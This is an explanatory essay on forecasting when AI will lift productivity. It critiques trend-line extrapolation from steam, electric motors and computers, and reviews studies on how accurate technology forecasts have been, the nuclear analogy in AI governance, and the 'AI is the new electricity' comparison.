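Suppose a forecaster follows this advice and uses steam, electric motors and computers. Their productivity lags were about 80 years from 1769, 36 years from 1883 and 44 years from 1951. The straight line that best fits these three points is

lag = 53.3 − 0.217 × (starting year − 1867.7).

On this line, the lag shrinks by about 22 years per century. If AI's transition began with ChatGPT in 2022, the forecast lag is 20 years, which puts the productivity surge in 2042.

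That sounds plausible, but the line misses the three known lags by 5, 14 and 9 years, and three points say very little about how large such misses usually are. A line has two adjustable numbers, its height and its slope. Fitting them to three points leaves one degree of freedom, which means a single independent piece of information about the scatter. The standard error of the forecast is

17.3 × √(1 + 1/3 + (2022 − 1867.7)² / 16,915) ≈ 28.7 years,

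where 17.3 is the estimated scatter around the line and 16,915 measures how widely the three starting years are spread. With plenty of data, a 95% interval would extend about two standard errors in each direction. With one degree of freedom it extends 12.7, so the forecast is

20 ± 365 years.

The interval for the surge therefore runs from 345 years before ChatGPT to 384 years after it. Fitting the line to the logarithms of the lags rules out negative lags, but the interval then runs from about eight days to 38,000 years after ChatGPT.

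The central forecast also depends on when AI began.

| Start of AI's transition | Forecast lag | Forecast surge | 95% interval for the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, the workshop that gave the field its name | 34 years | 1990 | −261 to 329 years |
| 2012, a breakthrough in image recognition | 22 years | 2034 | −331 to 375 years |
| 2017, the transformer | 21 years | 2038 | −338 to 380 years |
| 2022, ChatGPT | 20 years | 2042 | −345 to 384 years |

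Moving the start date from 1956 to 2022 delays the forecast surge by 52 years. American productivity did surge in about 1995, close to the date forecast from 1956, but that surge came from computers and had little to do with AI.

The dates for the older technologies matter just as much. If computers began in 1978, with the Intel 8086 processor, their lag was only 17 years. Changing that one date produces a new line that gives AI a lag of approximately zero, so the surge should have arrived in 2022, even though nothing about AI has changed in the calculation.

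Selection is another problem. The three technologies are on the list because they succeeded, and nobody calculates the productivity lag of one that never raised productivity. What a forecaster needs is

chance of a surge within 45 years = chance of any surge × chance that it comes within 45 years if it comes at all.

Two of the three lags were shorter than 45 years, which suggests a value of about two thirds for the last term. If only half of the technologies that once looked as promising had ever produced a surge, the answer would be half of that, or one third. Nuclear power may be one that never did, though many people in the 1950s expected it to transform the economy. The 1980s boom in expert systems, AI programs that followed hand-written rules, also ended in disappointment.

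The three cases are also not independent, although the formula for the interval assumes they are. Computers needed electricity, and AI needs both. The first companies to buy a computer already had a power supply, so the computer's lag does not include the decades others had spent building one. Anyone who fits a line through such cases may mistake the effect of existing equipment for a general law that transitions get shorter.

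The equipment people already have is still a good reason to expect AI to spread quickly. But they don't yet have the new procedures and rules that AI may require, so some parts of the transition may speed up less than others.

### Better forecasts from more cases

With more cases, forecasters can measure how wrong they usually are. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. For each technology, they chose dates in the past and forecast later costs using only data from the few years before each date. They then compared these 6,391 forecasts, which looked up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

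Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock.

Shocks accumulate, so errors grow with the length of the forecast. If the forecaster uses m past yearly changes to forecast h years ahead, the average squared error grows roughly in proportion to

h + h²/m.

With five past changes, this comes to 1.2 for a one-year forecast, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is the square root of this figure, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one year, and nine times as large at twenty. Using sixteen past changes would reduce the twenty-year error by about a third.

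The method produces a range of outcomes with probabilities. In 2013, solar panels cost $0.82 per watt and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. Farmer and Lafond expected this decline to continue, but gave about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. They could defend that figure because they had checked similar ranges against dozens of other technologies. Nobody can check the three-point line for AI in this way, because drawing it uses all three cases and leaves none to test it against.

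These results also have a selection problem. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop. They also adjusted the part of the model that describes how shocks in successive years are related to match the errors they found. Estimating it directly from the cost data would have made the ranges too narrow.

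The method is also limited to forecasting costs. Computing became cheaper for decades before national productivity surged, so even a perfect cost forecast would not have predicted when the surge would come.

### How past technology forecasts fared

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright found in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) that fewer than half had arrived by then. Bell Labs' summary of the study gives a success rate of about 80% for computers and communication, and 50% or less for each of the other eight fields. Steady trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, may have made computing easier to forecast.

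New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a larger study of forecast accuracy. In 2012, Carie Mullins and other analysts examined 300 documents for the US Department of Defense, extracted 2,279 forecasts and were able to check 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing.

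*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) reported that only two of the nine characteristics it examined made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were better at predicting when. People who use an analogy to predict when AI's effects will occur are often making a qualitative forecast over several decades, so both their method and their time range are the less accurate kind.

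Some long-range forecasts have been accurate, however. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, put the accuracy of military technology forecasts at 76% or better, depending on the definition. The forecasts in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* were made in the 1990s about weapons and equipment expected by 2020. Armed forces plan and pay for new weapons decades ahead, so some of these forecasters may have been describing programmes that had already begun.

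Comparing such percentages is risky. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet would meet that description in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

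Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. A 50% success rate is perfect calibration for forecasts made with 50% confidence, but a poor result for forecasts called "very likely", as Kahn and Wiener's were. There is also usually no simple baseline to compare forecasts with, such as extending the existing trend, so a high score may only mean that the predictions were easy. The study by Fye and colleagues compared forecasts with random guessing, but Open Philanthropy found that comparison unconvincing.

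### Inevitability and the nuclear analogy

Some forecasters look for a law that covers the whole history of technology instead of choosing a few cases. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an early attempt by the American historian Henry Adams. In the 1900s Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" for all technological progress from the regular doubling of coal output, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later made a similar argument from computer chips, and expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the 2040s.

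Sceptics can make the same mistake with a different curve. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected adoption to level off at around 72%. About 92% of Americans now use the internet. Modis presented the figure as a rough idea, but many people use such curves less cautiously.

Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mainly about how history works, and only secondarily about the technology. They also warn that believing the transformation is inevitable can help make it happen, because companies and governments that believe this will race to be first.

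Their warning about racing is persuasive, but they understate what evidence about the technology can settle. They wrote in January 2025, before AI agents improved rapidly on the Remote Labor Index. After that improvement, anyone who had doubted that AI could soon do a wide range of paid work had good reason to reconsider, whatever their view of history.

A more modest use of history is to draw lessons from one earlier case. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is software with uses across the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that it is much harder to detect than uranium. Hatz replies that many of the 43 works do not depend on the two technologies being alike. They use the nuclear case to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what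 failed, or to show that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously.

In 1946, the United States proposed that an international body control atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected this proposal, the Baruch Plan, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve America's lead. Some researchers infer that rivals will also reject an AI treaty that locks in one country's advantage. Others have asked whether AI could have an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors would struggle to monitor software, and this difference from nuclear technology has led several researchers to suggest monitoring chips instead.

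These uses are reasonable, but the Baruch Plan is a single case, and nobody can rerun 1946 with a fairer plan to see whether the Soviet Union would have accepted it. Hatz reports that researchers in the field acknowledge this problem.

### Is AI the new electricity?

Many analogies are too vague to test. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, propose that anyone who compares two technologies should name three things: the site, meaning the human activity where the technology acts; the logic by which it organises that activity; and the mechanism that does the organising. They also separate structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism itself, from contingent ones, which depend on people's choices and on circumstances. One structural consequence of the printing press was that people could produce thousands of identical copies of a text. The split in the Catholic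 Church was contingent, because it also required translators and princes willing to protect reformers.

Qadri and colleagues designed the method for AI's effects on culture and knowledge, but it also works for the economic claim that AI is the new electricity, a phrase the AI researcher Andrew Ng used in a 2017 talk. For electricity in a factory, the site was driving machines, the logic was to supply power separately wherever it was needed, and the mechanism was a motor at the end of a wire. For AI in an insurer's office, the site might be handling claims, the logic is to produce a decision or a letter from a description of the case, and the mechanism is a trained model that predicts one token after another.

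The comparison then breaks up into several claims, and the cause behind each one can be checked separately.

| What "the new electricity" could mean | The cause in factories | Does the cause apply to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Almost every industry will use it | A motor could drive almost any machine | Largely, for work with text, images or code |
| The largest gains come after firms redesign their work | Shafts had dictated where machines stood | Partly, since many procedures exist to save experts' time, but some uses need no redesign |
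| The gains will take about 36 years | Owners kept serviceable buildings, machines needed new designs, and cheap power came late | Mostly not, though laws and habits could cause delays of their own |

The timetable is the weakest part of the analogy because it depended on circumstances of the time, such as the price of electricity and the age of factory buildings. The claim about redesign is stronger because it rests on a cause that researchers can look for in offices today.

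Breaking the analogy between AI and electricity into parts also reveals a difference in how easily people can check the results. A motor's owner could see whether it was turning, but an insurer has to check letters written by AI for mistakes. Frey calls this checking a "verification tax", and it has no close parallel in the history of electricity.

Qadri and colleagues admit that people can disagree about which consequences are structural. Someone might argue that AI's mistakes are contingent, because companies could invest more in preventing them. Evidence about error rates could help settle that disagreement, which makes it more useful than an argument about whether AI "is" electricity.

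### What is left without a close precedent

Even if no precedent gives a date, history can help forecasters by suggesting causes, which in turn suggest what to measure. The history of electrification is a reason to ask how many firms have changed their procedures, as well as how many use AI. Ford's experience is a reason to ask whether managers can tell within days that a new arrangement works.

A single case can also refute a universal claim. Ford refutes the claim that organisations always need decades to rebuild their work, whether or not Ford was typical.

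Past cases can also set a range, provided that it is wide enough. Suppose AI's lag comes from the same distribution as the lags of steam, motors and computers. It is then equally likely to be the shortest of the four, the second shortest, the third or the longest. That gives

- a 25% chance of less than 36 years,
- a 50% chance of between 36 and 80 years,
- a 25% chance of more than 80 years.

Counting from 2022, there is a 25% chance that the surge comes before 2058 and a 50% chance that it comes between 2058 and 2102. This calculation doesn't assume a straight-line trend, but it still assumes that the cases are comparable and independent. A forecaster would need 39 past cases to get a 95% range in the same way.

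These odds are only a starting point. Firms can adopt a new AI model without rebuilding their premises, and AI may be able to do part of the reorganising, so it is reasonable to put the chance of a lag under 36 years well above 25%. Estimating how far above requires evidence about AI itself.

Asking experts does not remove the uncertainty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of this 69-year gap reflects the time needed to put the technology to use, but the wording of such questions also changes the answers. In a survey a year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

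Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a record of forecasts of human-level AI whose target dates have passed, so nobody can tell which methods are well calibrated. They recommend preparing for several scenarios and deciding in advance what evidence would change the plan. Examples of such evidence include AI systems completing, on their own, software projects that last several weeks, and AI doing more than half of AI research.

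Both of those signs concern what AI can do. The history of factories suggests adding signs of how people use it, such as the share of insurers that have redesigned how they handle claims. A government could collect that figure every year without first deciding whether AI's transition began in 1956 or 2022.
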